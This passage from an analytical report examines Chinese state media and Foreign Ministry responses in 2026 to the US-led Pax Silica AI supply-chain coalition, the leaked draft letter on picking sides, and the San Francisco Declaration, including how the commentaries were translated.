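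The argument about research is convincing for published papers and open code, which anyone can use. It is much less convincing for lithography machines and the most advanced chips, which come from a few companies that need government permission to export them. The argument about cost depends on members removing Chinese parts across the board, which nothing they had signed by June required. American AI companies also compete fiercely with one another, so losing Chinese rivals might cause less stagnation than the commentator supposed.

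### The draft letter

The dispute changed in mid-August. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that the United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined China's. Reuters had seen an internal State Department draft addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement.

Chinese readers could find long extracts of the text within a day. A Global Times news report, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), quoted the drafters' warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The drafters wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", which a government could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our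 own". They asked governments to "choose deliberately" and did not mention China.

The drafters wanted a signature on the founding document, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, to rule out certain partners, which is a lot to expect from a text that commits a government to general aims. Calling WAICO "duplicative" is also questionable, because its planned work overlaps only partly with that of a coalition built around supply chains.

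No American official explained the letter on the record, but one told Reuters anonymously that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The official also said it was hard to imagine a country joining the Chinese initiative and remaining a trusted partner, a remark that Chinese commentators eagerly quoted. ChinaTechNews (2026), an English-language trade site, summarised the wider purpose as limiting China's access to resources for advanced AI with military and economic uses.

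The security concern is reasonable, because a country that receives restricted American chips, or learns where its partners' supply chains are weak, could pass something useful to China. But a seat in WAICO would not by itself give China access to the chips or the information. Conditions on how a country uses and guards the chips would address the danger more directly than a rule about which organisations it may join.

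Kazakhstan already belonged to both groupings when the State Department proposed the rule, so at least one member was already in conflict with it. ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) noted that Kazakhstan's double membership had raised doubts about whether a country could stay close to both blocs.

It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not determine when it would go out or whether officials would change it first, and the anonymous official referred to continuing internal discussions. No public report up to early December shows that the 35 governments received it. If it was sent, it had not forced Kazakhstan to leave either grouping by late October, though the American signals that RFE/RL reported in September suggest Washington had not dropped the idea.

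### What Helberg had said in May

The leak was especially awkward because Helberg had recently promised the opposite. According to Hu Dingkun's Science and Technology Daily commentary *强迫他国在AI领域“选边站队”不得人心* (2026), Helberg told Singapore's Straits Times in May that Pax Silica was not an exclusive organisation and that signatories did not have to choose between the United States and China. Hu thought Helberg was trying to reassure Southeast Asian governments and attract them to the coalition.

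AsiaOne's *US, China not forcing Asean to choose sides* (2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said on 23 July that the US and China both approached the ASEAN countries in a "careful, deliberate and constructive way" and were not making them pick a side. He was speaking about relations in general, a week after WAICO's founding and about three weeks before the leak.

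Chinese commentators called the letter a broken promise. The charge is partly fair, but they left out that WAICO opened to governments only after Helberg spoke in May. He may have meant that Pax Silica members could go on trading with China, whereas the later draft concerned membership of a rival body. That distinction probably did little to reassure Kazakhstan, whose government had signed in June after hearing that it would not have to choose.

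### Five days of replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington replied first. Its spokesperson opposed "politicizing trade and technology issues" and said such actions would "serve no one's interests". Four commentaries followed between 16 and 20 August.

China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, published *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (China Daily, 2026) as an editorial, so it represented the paper's own position. Global Times published *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026), also in English, and People's Daily Online republished it. The website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, followed in Chinese with *揭开“硅和平联盟”的虚伪面纱* (Zhong Yan, 2026), or "Lifting the hypocritical veil of the 'Silicon Peace Alliance'". Zhong Yan is probably a pen name. Hu's commentary in Science and Technology Daily came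 out a few hours later.

| Reply | Main charge | Evidence | Alternative | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Daily, 16 August | Coercion and zero-sum thinking | The draft letter; the embassy's statement | A central role for the UN, open-source models, training, WAICO | Formal, like a diplomatic rebuke |
| Global Times, 17 August | A "political iron curtain" that cannot hold | Trade interdependence; China's space station; Chinese chips | A China-led technology ecosystem, with no institution named | Dramatic and confident of victory |
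| Zhong Yan, Qiushi's website, 19 August | "AI hegemony" | The draft letter; Helberg's May statement; an American analyst | The UN and WAICO | Ideological and accusatory |
| Hu, Science and Technology Daily, 20 August | "Sci-tech hegemonism" and a broken promise | The same, plus Kazakhstan and a Chilean think tank | Freedom to combine suppliers; US-Chinese cooperation | Argumentative, with more examples |

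Hu made the best use of the leak. He wrote that the Americans regularly complain that other countries threaten their supply chains and had built an alliance in the name of supply chain security, but were now using the supply chain to threaten the countries that worked with them. Helberg had compared dependency to a leash in his January speech. The comparison also applies to dependence on the United States, and a government that buys American chips to escape Chinese pressure may not welcome American pressure in its place.

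The United States could answer that every coalition sets conditions for membership and that a government that dislikes them can stay out. How far this answers Hu depends on what a country would lose by being excluded. In the quoted parts of the draft, the threatened penalty was the loss of a place in the coalition. Hu inferred that Washington might also cut off advanced chips and closed AI models, which would be coercion by most definitions.

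Hu's examples are better than those in the other three pieces because they concern countries that face the choice, Kazakhstan and Chile. According to Hu, the Chilean think tank AthenaLab found in July that joining Pax Silica had in theory given Chile priority access to leading American AI, but that Chile still depended on foreign technology. AthenaLab thought Chile should ask what workable alternatives existed outside the coalition, including Chinese open-source models. This supports keeping several suppliers but is hardly an argument for preferring China, since a Chilean company that relied on Chinese models would also depend on foreign technology.

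Both Hu and Zhong Yan argued that security was a pretext for containing China. As proof they cited Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, who had described an economic bloc to compete with China across the whole range of AI technology. They were probably drawing on the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, which describes a coalition of trusted partners to "compete with China" on AI supply chains. But competing with a country is different from containing it, and China competes in the same markets. The anonymous official's remark about trusted partners was better evidence.

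#### Would exclusion fail?

Global Times gave the fullest argument that the American plan could not succeed. It said the United States would lose the world's largest market for AI applications. Countries under pressure would hurt their factories by leaving China, or lose the most advanced computing power by leaving the United States. Since neither choice made sense, the paper argued, they would hedge and obey the policy only in words.

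This is a sensible account of what many governments would do, and Kazakhstan has done much the same. It also contains an uncommon admission from Chinese commentators that American computing power is the best available and that countries would miss it. The State Department therefore does have the leverage it was trying to use.

The commentary is less consistent about China. It says AI depends so heavily on international cooperation that no government can divide it, but also that a blockade would push China to build an independent system that leaves the American alliance a "self-enclosed island". If China can build such a system, then governments can divide AI, even if Washington would dislike the result.

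The commentary's examples have the same difficulty. Exclusion from the International Space Station did not keep China out of space, since it went on to build its own station, Tiangong. But two stations with separate crews are a poor example of open cooperation. The commentary also cites RISC-V, a free and open standard for designing processors, as having flourished in China under American chip bans. RISC-V began at the University of California, Berkeley, so its growth in China is better evidence that open designs are hard to restrict than that China is independent.

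Citing the Wall Street Journal, Qi and Yin reported that Apple was testing memory chips from two Chinese companies, CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies, because AI data centres had caused a shortage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration did not want Apple to buy them. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, would not confirm the tests but said "we have to look at all options". If one of America's richest companies finds it difficult to do without Chinese suppliers, smaller firms in partner countries will find it harder. The example has limits because the chips are ordinary memory and might go only into devices that Apple sells in China.

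#### Hegemony and the Chinese alternative

"Hegemony" is an old and serious charge in Chinese foreign policy language. It means that a power dominates other countries, which is much worse than protecting its own industry. Zhong Yan built an argument around the word, while China Daily used it in passing.

In that account, the United States has long turned its lead in key technologies, digital platforms, data and rule-making into power over the world order, and it resorts to political pressure and technological blockade when others challenge that lead. Chinese models had recently made large gains in coding, mathematics and handling text and images together. Some were now among the world's best, and American anxiety had grown as a result. Zhong Yan defined "AI hegemony" as turning science and technology into a political matter, a tool and a weapon. The piece also attacked the "small circle",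 the phrase the November commentators would use.

A signed commentary on *Qiushi*'s website is less authoritative than a major article in the journal, but it shows that by August the Party's own theorists considered Pax Silica worth a theoretical label. In December, the Foreign Ministry had spoken only about fair competition and stable supply chains.

Zhong Yan complained that Pax Silica set strict entry conditions for developing countries but offered no dedicated funding and no real help with infrastructure. Given the Pax Silica Fund, it would have been more accurate to say that the United States had promised money but not produced it.

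On paper, China appeared to offer more. China Daily listed open-source models, training for developing countries and WAICO. Qi and Yin added China's promise of 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. This is more concrete than most offers in China's AI initiatives, but it amounts to at most a few dozen people a year in each country.

ChinaTechNews wrote in the same week that Beijing was itself considering restrictions on overseas access to Chinese models. None of the replies mentioned this, though it could threaten the openness that was the most valuable part of the offer. A developing country that chose Chinese AI for its openness could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but Beijing could restrict its access to later versions.

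#### Two commentaries with one set of evidence

The pieces by Zhong Yan and Hu appeared less than four hours apart, late on 19 August and early on 20 August. Both cite Ray, the anonymous official and Helberg's interview. They describe the origins of Pax Silica in nearly the same words, and both use the idiom *chu er fan er*, going back on one's word, to describe the American change of position. Perhaps the two writers worked from the same briefing material, or one had seen the other's draft. In either case, the pieces would not be two independent Chinese judgements of Pax Silica.

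They aimed at different readers, though. Zhong Yan, writing for people who follow Party theory, wanted international bodies, including WAICO, to end a few countries' and companies' control over technical standards. Hu mentioned WAICO only as a body Kazakhstan had joined. He granted that American technology was attractive, presented Chinese open-source AI as better value, and ended by asking the United States and China to cooperate on safety and on spreading the benefits of AI.

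Hu's commentary ran in a Science and Technology Daily column called "Zheng Ting" (正听). Three months later, the same column ran Zhang Mengran's *正听丨《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (张, 2026). Zhang accused the San Francisco signatories of politicising the supply chain and again cited Western think tanks to argue against Washington.

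## 16 to 23 November 2026: the Foreign Ministry's short answer and the Shenzhen summits

The Foreign Ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration at its daily briefing on the afternoon of 16 November, Beijing time, when it was still 15 November in California. A Bloomberg reporter said that the United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other parties, and asked whether it would affect the coming meeting between the Chinese and American presidents and whether China would raise it there.

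Mao Ning answered in three sentences. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026), she called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form "exclusive groupings". She wanted every country to cooperate on developing and governing AI. On the presidents' meeting, she said only that "the two sides are in communication".

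Mao's answer addressed neither half of the question. She did not name the United States, Pax Silica or the declaration, and she did not threaten a response. But she was more critical than Guo Jiakun had been in December 2025, when he spoke about fair competition and stable supply chains and did not mention exclusive groups.

Her main sentence closely follows the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, so she could have given it without knowing much about the new declaration. The quick reply shows that officials had a suitable line ready, but it is weak evidence that they had studied the text.

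### "Exclusive groupings" and a closed small circle

The Chinese version of the answer was slightly sharper than the English one. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) quotes Mao as opposing *fengbi paita de xiao quanzi*, literally a "closed, exclusive small circle". The ministry's translators dropped "closed" and translated "small circle" as the more neutral "groupings".

Chinese nouns do not show whether they are singular or plural, so a Chinese listener could take the phrase to mean this particular circle, while the English plural makes it sound like a general principle. The Chinese version also says that China has *consistently* held this view, which tells listeners that the position is not new. The English version omits that word.

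These differences are too small to show that Beijing was sending one message at home and another abroad, but they do give foreign governments milder wording to quote back to Chinese diplomats. Science and Technology Daily later used the literal translation, "exclusive small circle", in English, which was blunter than the ministry's English wording.

Chinese editors also chose different parts of the answer to emphasise:

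- A report from the state broadcaster CCTV, which the news site Jiemian posted at 15:41 as *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), had the small circle in its headline.
- China News Service put the presidents' continuing communication in its headline and left the pact out.
- The website of Beijing Daily, the city's Party newspaper, put both the pact and the small circle in the headline the next morning, in 京报网's *美国同9国签署了关于人工智能供应链的协议* (2026).

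Only Beijing Daily's version included both parts of Bloomberg's question. The other two left out the part about whether China would raise the pact with Trump. The omission may have been to save space, but an editor in Beijing would also have had little reason to print an unanswered question about Xi's agenda two days before the summit.

### A harsher answer the next day

At the Foreign Ministry briefing on 17 November, a reporter from Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, asked Guo Jiakun about a US Commerce Department rule of 16 October on remote access to advanced chips. The reporter said the rule would require exporters to get a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, because of a higher risk that the chips would be diverted to China.

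*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026) records a much angrier reply than Mao's. Guo accused the United States by name of "overstretching the concept of national security" and targeting China's high-tech industry. He called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction means that a country applies its own laws to people and companies abroad. He also said that the rule went against the understandings between the two countries and that China would "do what is necessary" to defend its rights and interests.

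Two days earlier, the signatories in San Francisco had recognised the importance of addressing economic coercion, plainly with China in mind. Guo made the same accusation against the government that had organised the signing. He did not mention the declaration, though Singapore's position would have been a good argument against the value of joining. Singapore was a signatory and, according to the reporter, one of the countries that would need licences.

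The ministry had responded to several other technology disputes that autumn. In September, Xinhua's *外交部：中美都是人工智能大国 应加强合作* (2026) reported Mao's reply to an American accusation that Chinese companies had copied American AI. National Business Daily covered her answer of 12 November in *外交部：美方应当停止编造所谓的间谍叙事* (2026), and the technology site TMTPost covered the ministry's answer the next day in *外交部：中方一贯反对滥用出口管制措施* (2026). The answer of 18 November is in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 18, 2026* (2026).

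| Date | Subject of the question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | American claims that Chinese firms copied US AI | The US should not smear China; both are major AI powers and should cooperate |
| 12 November | Alleged Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, the American chipmaker | The US should stop inventing spy stories as a pretext for a technology blockade |
| 13 November | American efforts to stop Chinese firms from using US computing power through other countries | China opposes the abuse of export controls; both sides should keep trade relations stable |
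| 16 November | The San Francisco Declaration | No ideological lines or exclusive groupings; the US not named |
| 17 November | The US rule on advanced chips | Economic coercion; China will do what is necessary |
| 18 November | Nvidia's decision to stop shipping its H200 chips to China | China has already made its position clear |

The ministry still attacked American technology policy as the summit approached, and Guo gave his harshest answer the day before Trump arrived in Shenzhen. If Mao's answer on 16 November was mild, a general order to be polite to Washington probably doesn't fully explain it.

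A simpler reading is that the ministry objected most strongly to measures that would hurt Chinese companies directly, as the chip rule would by requiring licences. The declaration created no export controls, so Chinese companies had not lost anything yet, and a promise to defend their interests would have sounded odd.

The comparison cannot prove this, however, because the two reporters asked different kinds of question. Phoenix TV invited Guo to comment on the rule itself, while Bloomberg asked Mao about a meeting between two presidents, and few spokespeople would use such a question to start a quarrel. Guo's reply also came a month after the Commerce Department issued the rule. Perhaps the ministry wanted a chance to talk about it, but the transcript does not show how the question came about. The two public answers also do not show what Chinese diplomats told the signatories in private,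 or whether officials were already preparing countermeasures.

### What the leaders said about AI in Shenzhen

Xi hosted the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, three days after the signing of the San Francisco Declaration. Five of the declaration's ten signatories belong to APEC: the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

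State media had been promoting AI cooperation in the region before the leaders arrived. About an hour after the first reports of Mao's answer, Xinhua published *In Shenzhen, a glimpse into the future of Asia-Pacific AI cooperation* (2026). The feature begins with a robot-fighting contest and a Malaysian researcher's joke that one of the fighters might someday guard an orchard. It puts the 2025 revenue of Shenzhen's core AI industry at about 220 billion yuan ($33 billion). It also describes the work of SmartMore, a company whose systems find tiny manufacturing defects, with partners in Japan and South Korea.

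Both governments had just signed the declaration, but the feature does not discuss this. It was probably in preparation before the signing. It still illustrates the commercial side of the Chinese case better than most commentaries, because it describes cooperation that companies find useful.

On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials' meetings that year, said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI. According to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), he described their focus as safe deployment and responsible application. The United States and China can both support those aims without agreeing on chips.

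#### Xi's speech and the APEC texts

Xi spoke to business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit on 18 November. In a brief passage, the most relevant in Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, he said governments should build partnerships in science and technology and "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and AI". In a separate passage on trade, he asked them to keep industrial and supply chains "stable and unimpeded".

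He complained that "unilateralism and protectionism are rampant" and asked whether the region should "open doors or close doors", but mentioned neither Pax Silica nor WAICO in these passages. An American listener could easily connect these remarks with export controls or the signing in San Francisco, but they would also suit a speech about tariffs, and Chinese leaders have talked this way for years.

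The business summit issued its own document, which called for an open regional economy and inclusive growth through technological innovation, according to Xinhua's *APEC CEO Summit 2026 releases Shenzhen initiative, calling for shared prosperity* (2026).

The leaders' declaration, which the Chinese government published as the "Shenzhen Outlook", mentions AI by name even less. Its paragraph on new technology commends an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 and otherwise refers to "digital and emerging technologies" (APEC, 2026). The leaders also endorsed a separate text on jobs and growth, Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), whose title uses the same phrase instead of "AI".

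In the Outlook, the leaders also supported resilient supply chains, efforts to "address chokepoints", and critical infrastructure that keeps goods moving. Much of this language would fit the San Francisco Declaration, but APEC includes China and wants trade corridors to remain open, while the ten signatories want to protect technology and infrastructure from outsiders they distrust.

The leaders also recognised the importance of transparency about measures that may disrupt supply chains. China could cite that against American chip controls, and the United States against Chinese rare-earth licences. They stressed respect for intellectual property in the development of new technology, which would suit American officials who accuse Chinese firms of copying. APEC works by consensus, so a sentence against exclusive groupings would have needed the agreement of five governments that had just signed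 the San Francisco Declaration.

China also announced new cooperation bodies in Shenzhen for digital technology, cross-border data flows, clean energy and small businesses. The Shanghai news site The Paper reported them two weeks later in *打造科技-产业外交新模式* (2026), an analysis that compared Pax Silica with China's own diplomacy. These bodies may eventually matter more to companies than the leaders' wording, but they will need staff and money first.

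#### Xi, Trump and Putin

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to make sure AI "always remains under human control". The official account does not mention Pax Silica or the declaration.

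This is the closest available answer to Bloomberg's second question, but it is not conclusive, because governments choose what to include in these accounts. Xi may have raised the pact privately, in which case the Chinese side decided not to publicize it.

The choice of subject fits the rest of the year's diplomacy. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that the two governments had agreed at earlier summits to communicate better about AI risks and to extend the trade truce until 10 January 2027. They can talk about AI safety while competing over chips and suppliers, so Xi's remark was not a softer version of the complaint about small circles.

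Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined them for a three-way summit the same day. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points:

- reform of the United Nations
- the supply of refined petroleum products and stable energy flows
- limits on the International Criminal Court and similar bodies
- a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons

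None of them concerns AI. This reveals little about Pax Silica, because the meeting was about peace and strategic stability, and Russia has a small part in the AI supply chain. But Chinese commentators had nothing from the week's most unusual summit to cite against the San Francisco Declaration.

### The week before the commentary

Between 16 and 23 November, Chinese coverage of the declaration consisted of news reports and Mao's answer. Guancha's report, on 凤凰网, described the American supply-chain effort in its own words as aimed at China, then immediately quoted Mao's statement of principle in its opening paragraph.

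No state outlet is known to have published a commentary on the declaration during those days, though a short item on a Chinese social media account could easily have escaped notice. The first known commentary is Zhang's in Science and Technology Daily, timestamped 01:01 on 24 November, more than seven days after Mao's answer. The English version followed at 14:49 the same day.

Neither the newspaper nor any official has explained the delay, so every explanation is an inference.

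**Summit diplomacy.** Chinese leaders had good reason to keep the Shenzhen meetings friendly. Ng reports that Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. On the evening of 18 November, Global Times published Feng (2026), *Xi welcomes Trump, meets Putin and Lee as APEC diplomacy gathers pace*, in which Chinese experts praised such meetings for managing differences. An article attacking an American-led coalition would have clashed with that coverage, and an editor would not have needed an order to hold it for a few days.

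But Guo's answer of 17 November shows that officials could still criticise the United States in public, even though Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. State media had also attacked the draft letter in August, the month before Xi went to Washington. So Chinese editors do not avoid the subject whenever a summit is coming, though they may be more careful while the American president is in the country.

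Science and Technology Daily may simply have taken a week to write and edit Zhang's piece. Hu Dingkun's August commentary in the same column had appeared four days after China Daily's editorial on the draft letter, so the paper had not rushed then either. The column does not seem to have a fixed day, since Hu's piece came out on a Thursday and Zhang's on a Tuesday. This explanation is attractive mainly because it requires no political decision, but it cannot be tested without knowing when Zhang started writing.

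Chinese state media probably treated the declaration as a low priority. It had no immediate effect on trade, did not name China and repeated much of what Pax Silica members had already said. China Daily and Global Times both replied within days to the August draft letter, which was a direct threat, but in November neither is known to have published a commentary before Science and Technology Daily did. The summit is a weaker explanation, because the leaders had finished in Shenzhen by 19 November and the more senior papers could have replied on the 20th.

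Editors may also have been waiting for the expected European signatures, since a commentary on a larger pact would have been more newsworthy. The dates fit, but nothing else supports the idea.

The silence was probably due mostly to the declaration's low priority, though the summit may have prolonged it by a few days. The available evidence gives little reason to think that Chinese leaders spent the week preparing a coordinated reply.

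## 24 and 25 November 2026: what the three commentaries say

Science and Technology Daily published essentially one commentary in three forms. Zhang Mengran's Chinese original and a long English version appeared on 24 November, and a short English text with a video followed on 25 November. All three rest on Zhang's argument, so they count as one Chinese opinion of the San Francisco Declaration rather than three independent ones.

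### Bylines and versions

The bylines make this hard to see. Science and Technology Daily credited the long English version to "Staff Reporters" rather than Zhang, although the text follows the Chinese almost paragraph by paragraph. A foreign reader could easily take it for the newsroom's collective view. The short English text was credited to Zhang and to Zhong Jianli, who also edited it. The paper did not label either English text as a translation.

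Work on the long English version probably began before the Chinese one appeared. The newspaper's website seems to number articles in the order staff create them, and the English version has a lower number than the Chinese original. It comes four places after an English feature dated 23 November. If the numbers work this way, staff were preparing the two versions at the same time, which might explain some of the differences between them.

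The paper had also followed Hu Dingkun's August column with a short English item, *Forcing Others to Pick Sides in AI Gains No Support* (Tang, 2026). It appeared on 25 August, five days after Hu's piece, with a headline that closely translated Hu's, but it did not mention Hu. In about 80 words, Tang argued that countries naturally want several AI partners and that making them choose is "typical tech hegemonism". Tang ended by predicting that the United States would find itself isolated, with few allies. Three months later, nine governments signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, and Zhang did not repeat the prediction.

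| | Chinese commentary | Long English version | Short English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 November, 01:01 | 24 November, 14:49 | 25 November, 15:49 |
| Credited to | Zhang Mengran | "Staff Reporters" | Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli |
| Charge about the AI supply chain | Politicising it and making it ideological | The same | "Politicizing and blockading" it |
| Term for the group | Closed, exclusive "small circle" | "Exclusive blocs" | "Exclusive small circle" |
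| Term for removing China | "De-Sinicization" | "China's decoupling" | "Excluding China" |
| Use of the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank | The founding declaration is a non-binding political signal | The initiative has shared principles but no implementation mechanism yet | None |
| Chinese AI initiative named | Global AI Governance Initiative | Global AI Governance Initiative | None |

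The long English version is about 700 words long, and the short text is about 140. The short text keeps the accusations but leaves out every outside source and everything about China's own policy.

### From supply chains to American leadership

The signatories did not say that the pact is about China, so Zhang first relies on the Financial Times to establish this. The long English version quotes the newspaper as describing an effort to "protect AI supply chains from China". Zhang then gives Mao Ning's answer of 16 November, nearly word for word as the Shanghai business news outlet Yicai reported it in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Zhang leaves out the question about the summit and presents Mao's sentence on small circles as China's response to the declaration.

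Zhang's main accusation is that the signatories are putting the labels of rival camps on an international division of labour and attaching political conditions to technical cooperation, at a time when the world expects the major powers to cooperate on AI. In Zhang's account, supply chains that ought to serve innovation become tools of strategic competition.

Zhang then argues that a declaration looks too feeble to reverse the globalisation of AI. Programmers around the world improve algorithms together through open-source projects, hardware comes from factories in many countries, and applications need a variety of markets. In Zhang's example, a mature AI system might combine algorithmic frameworks from North America, manufacturing from East Asia, ideas about governance from Europe and uses from emerging markets. In Zhang's view, market forces produced this arrangement, so politicians cannot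 easily break it up.

Zhang concludes from this that forcing China out of supply chains would raise costs, slow the development of technology, and deprive companies of important markets and chances to apply their products. In Zhang's view, it would constrain development without guaranteeing security. Zhang cites an article on the tech site Shattered for the point about costs but gives no figures for any of these losses. The ten governments also agreed only to reduce excessive dependence, which is less drastic than the removal of China that Zhang argues against.

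The long versions then turn to China itself. Zhang attributes the growth of Chinese AI both to investment in innovation and to China's place in global industry, and promises that China will not shut its doors in response to others building walls, or give up control of key technology. As evidence that pressure has backfired, Zhang cites a June Associated Press report that American export controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow and weakened Nvidia's position in China.

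The ten governments could have made much the same two promises, since they also want to keep trading while controlling the technology they consider critical. According to Times of Oman's report of the declaration, they promote both innovation and protection. Zhang treats this combination as prudent for China but as bloc politics for the signatories. The short text omits the passage containing the promises.

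Zhang then moves from supply chains to governance. The declaration deals mostly with protecting technology and infrastructure, while Zhang argues that AI governance concerns all humanity and that a few countries should not treat participation as a privilege they can grant. This shifts the dispute to a subject Beijing is comfortable discussing. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported that Xi had told the Shanghai conference in July that developing and governing AI should be a global effort. Zhang supports the governance argument with a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on middle powers that join several arrangements at once.

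At the end, Zhang accepts that the United States leads in AI but argues that it cannot keep its lead through exclusion. Zhang says that rules have to prove their appeal in practice and that stronger countries have a greater duty to provide open, stable and predictable public goods. The commentary contains no threat of countermeasures. It closes with a call to abandon small-circle thinking, which a government could accept without admitting much.

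Zhang considers the pact too weak to change the AI industry, yet accuses its signatories of turning the industry's supply chains into tools of rivalry. These claims seem to conflict, but they could both be true if the danger comes from a wider American policy and the declaration is only a minor part of it. Zhang may well believe this, but doesn't argue for it.

### What changed in English

The Chinese term for what the signatories supposedly want is *qu Zhongguo hua*, "de-Sinicization". Chinese readers know it from disputes over Taiwan, where Beijing uses it for efforts to remove Chinese history and culture from schools and public life. It makes a choice of suppliers sound like an attack on the nation. The long English version's phrase, "China's decoupling", is much less charged and closer to the language of Western trade policy. It could also mean that China is the one pulling away.

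The short text uses the clearer phrase "excluding China" and puts it in quotation marks, as Zhang had done with the Chinese term. In Chinese, such marks often show that a writer is using a label disapprovingly. An English reader is more likely to assume that someone is being quoted, perhaps the signatories, but their declaration does not name China.

The long English version also changed "small circle", which Zhang uses twice in Chinese, once for Mao's statement and once in the closing appeal. Both times it became "exclusive blocs", although the Foreign Ministry's English transcript had "exclusive groupings". The paper called AI a "common asset" of humanity where the ministry had "shared asset". The ministry had published its wording eight days earlier, so the translators apparently did not copy it, which is a small sign that nobody was imposing a single English script on officials and state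 media.

"Blockading" appears only in the short text of 25 November. On the 24th, both long versions accused the signatories of politicising the supply chain and making it ideological, which is a complaint about motives. A blockade stops goods from getting through, but the declaration created no common export controls. The word may have come from *fengsuo*, the usual Chinese term in complaints about a "technology blockade". The Foreign Ministry had made that complaint on 12 November about other American measures, against which the charge was easier to defend.

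Several other differences are harder to notice:

- In Chinese, Zhang warns that countries which exclude China will deprive *their own* companies of markets. The long English version has "companies in other countries", which loses the point that the policy hurts those who adopt it. The short text restores "their own".
- Zhang writes that China will not hand others the *initiative* at key links in the chain. In the long English version China refuses to surrender "control over critical technologies and capabilities", a broader and firmer claim.
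- Zhang cites Shattered as finding that buying only from allies is usually expensive and *will* push costs up. In English such efforts "could" do so. The English editors also dropped Zhang's description of the site as part Dutch and part American, and added the date of the article.
- The Chinese version includes CSIS's judgement, as Zhang reports it, that the contest over AI governance is still open. The long English version leaves this out.

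The long versions differ most in how they use Elcano. Both cite its analysis from January 2026, ten months before the San Francisco Declaration, and say that it concerned the original initiative. Zhang reports its conclusion that the founding declaration was a non-binding statement of intent, to be read as a political signal rather than a new set of policies. The long English version instead quotes the analysis directly on the shared principles on which future cooperation will be based, which are "still without an implementation mechanism".

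Whoever made the change also adjusted the next sentence, so they had thought about how the passage worked. The Chinese version describes this "signal" as looking feeble against the reality of a global industry, and the English version replaces "signal" with "principles". Perhaps an English editor wanted an exact quotation where Zhang had paraphrased.

The substitution slightly weakens Zhang's case. A political signal that is not a new policy sounds finished and harmless, but principles on which governments will base future cooperation suggest that more will follow. A reader of the English could fairly ask what has happened since January, and the answer would include the San Francisco Declaration.

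The long English version is softer in several places but firmer about Chinese control of technology, and the bluntest word is in the short English text. These changes do not show that the paper is harsher at home than abroad. Different editors with different amounts of space would produce much the same mixture.

### China's alternative, without WAICO

Zhang describes what China offers in less than a sentence, citing its proposal of the Global AI Governance Initiative and its promotion of inclusive cooperation in digital industry ("digital economy" in the English version) as evidence that it has always practised openness. The initiative is only a statement of principles, and the second example could refer to almost any Chinese technology project abroad.

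None of the three commentaries mentions WAICO, a treaty organisation. This is surprising because China had ratified the WAICO agreement less than three weeks earlier, and the government was promoting the organisation that month. The commentaries could have cited it as proof that China does more than complain.

It had been prominent in similar pieces over the summer. Xinhua's *Sharing Innovation* (2026), an English-language commentary from 17 July, argued that AI advances through openness, not isolation, which is also Zhang's central claim. It cited the signing of the WAICO agreement the evening before as a timely reminder about global governance.

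In an August article on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan presented WAICO and the United Nations as part of the remedy. Zhong Yan also called on governments to include developing countries in decisions about AI, coordinate their strategies and rules, and respect each country's "digital sovereignty".

Zhang's proposal is thin by comparison. It includes no institution and doesn't mention the UN, and Zhang never uses the word "hegemony". Zhong Yan wrote a paragraph on developing countries, saying they should choose their own technical path and avoid depending on any single system. Zhang mentions emerging markets once, as places that supply uses for AI, while North America supplies the algorithms and East Asia the factories. That probably describes much of the industry today accurately, but it fits badly with China's message that every country has an equal right to develop AI.

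Zhong Yan and Zhang were responding to different documents, which explains much of this. Zhong Yan was answering the State Department's draft letter, which warned governments against joining rival AI groupings, and so had to defend WAICO. The published passages of the San Francisco Declaration contain no such warning, so Zhang could answer it without mentioning WAICO.

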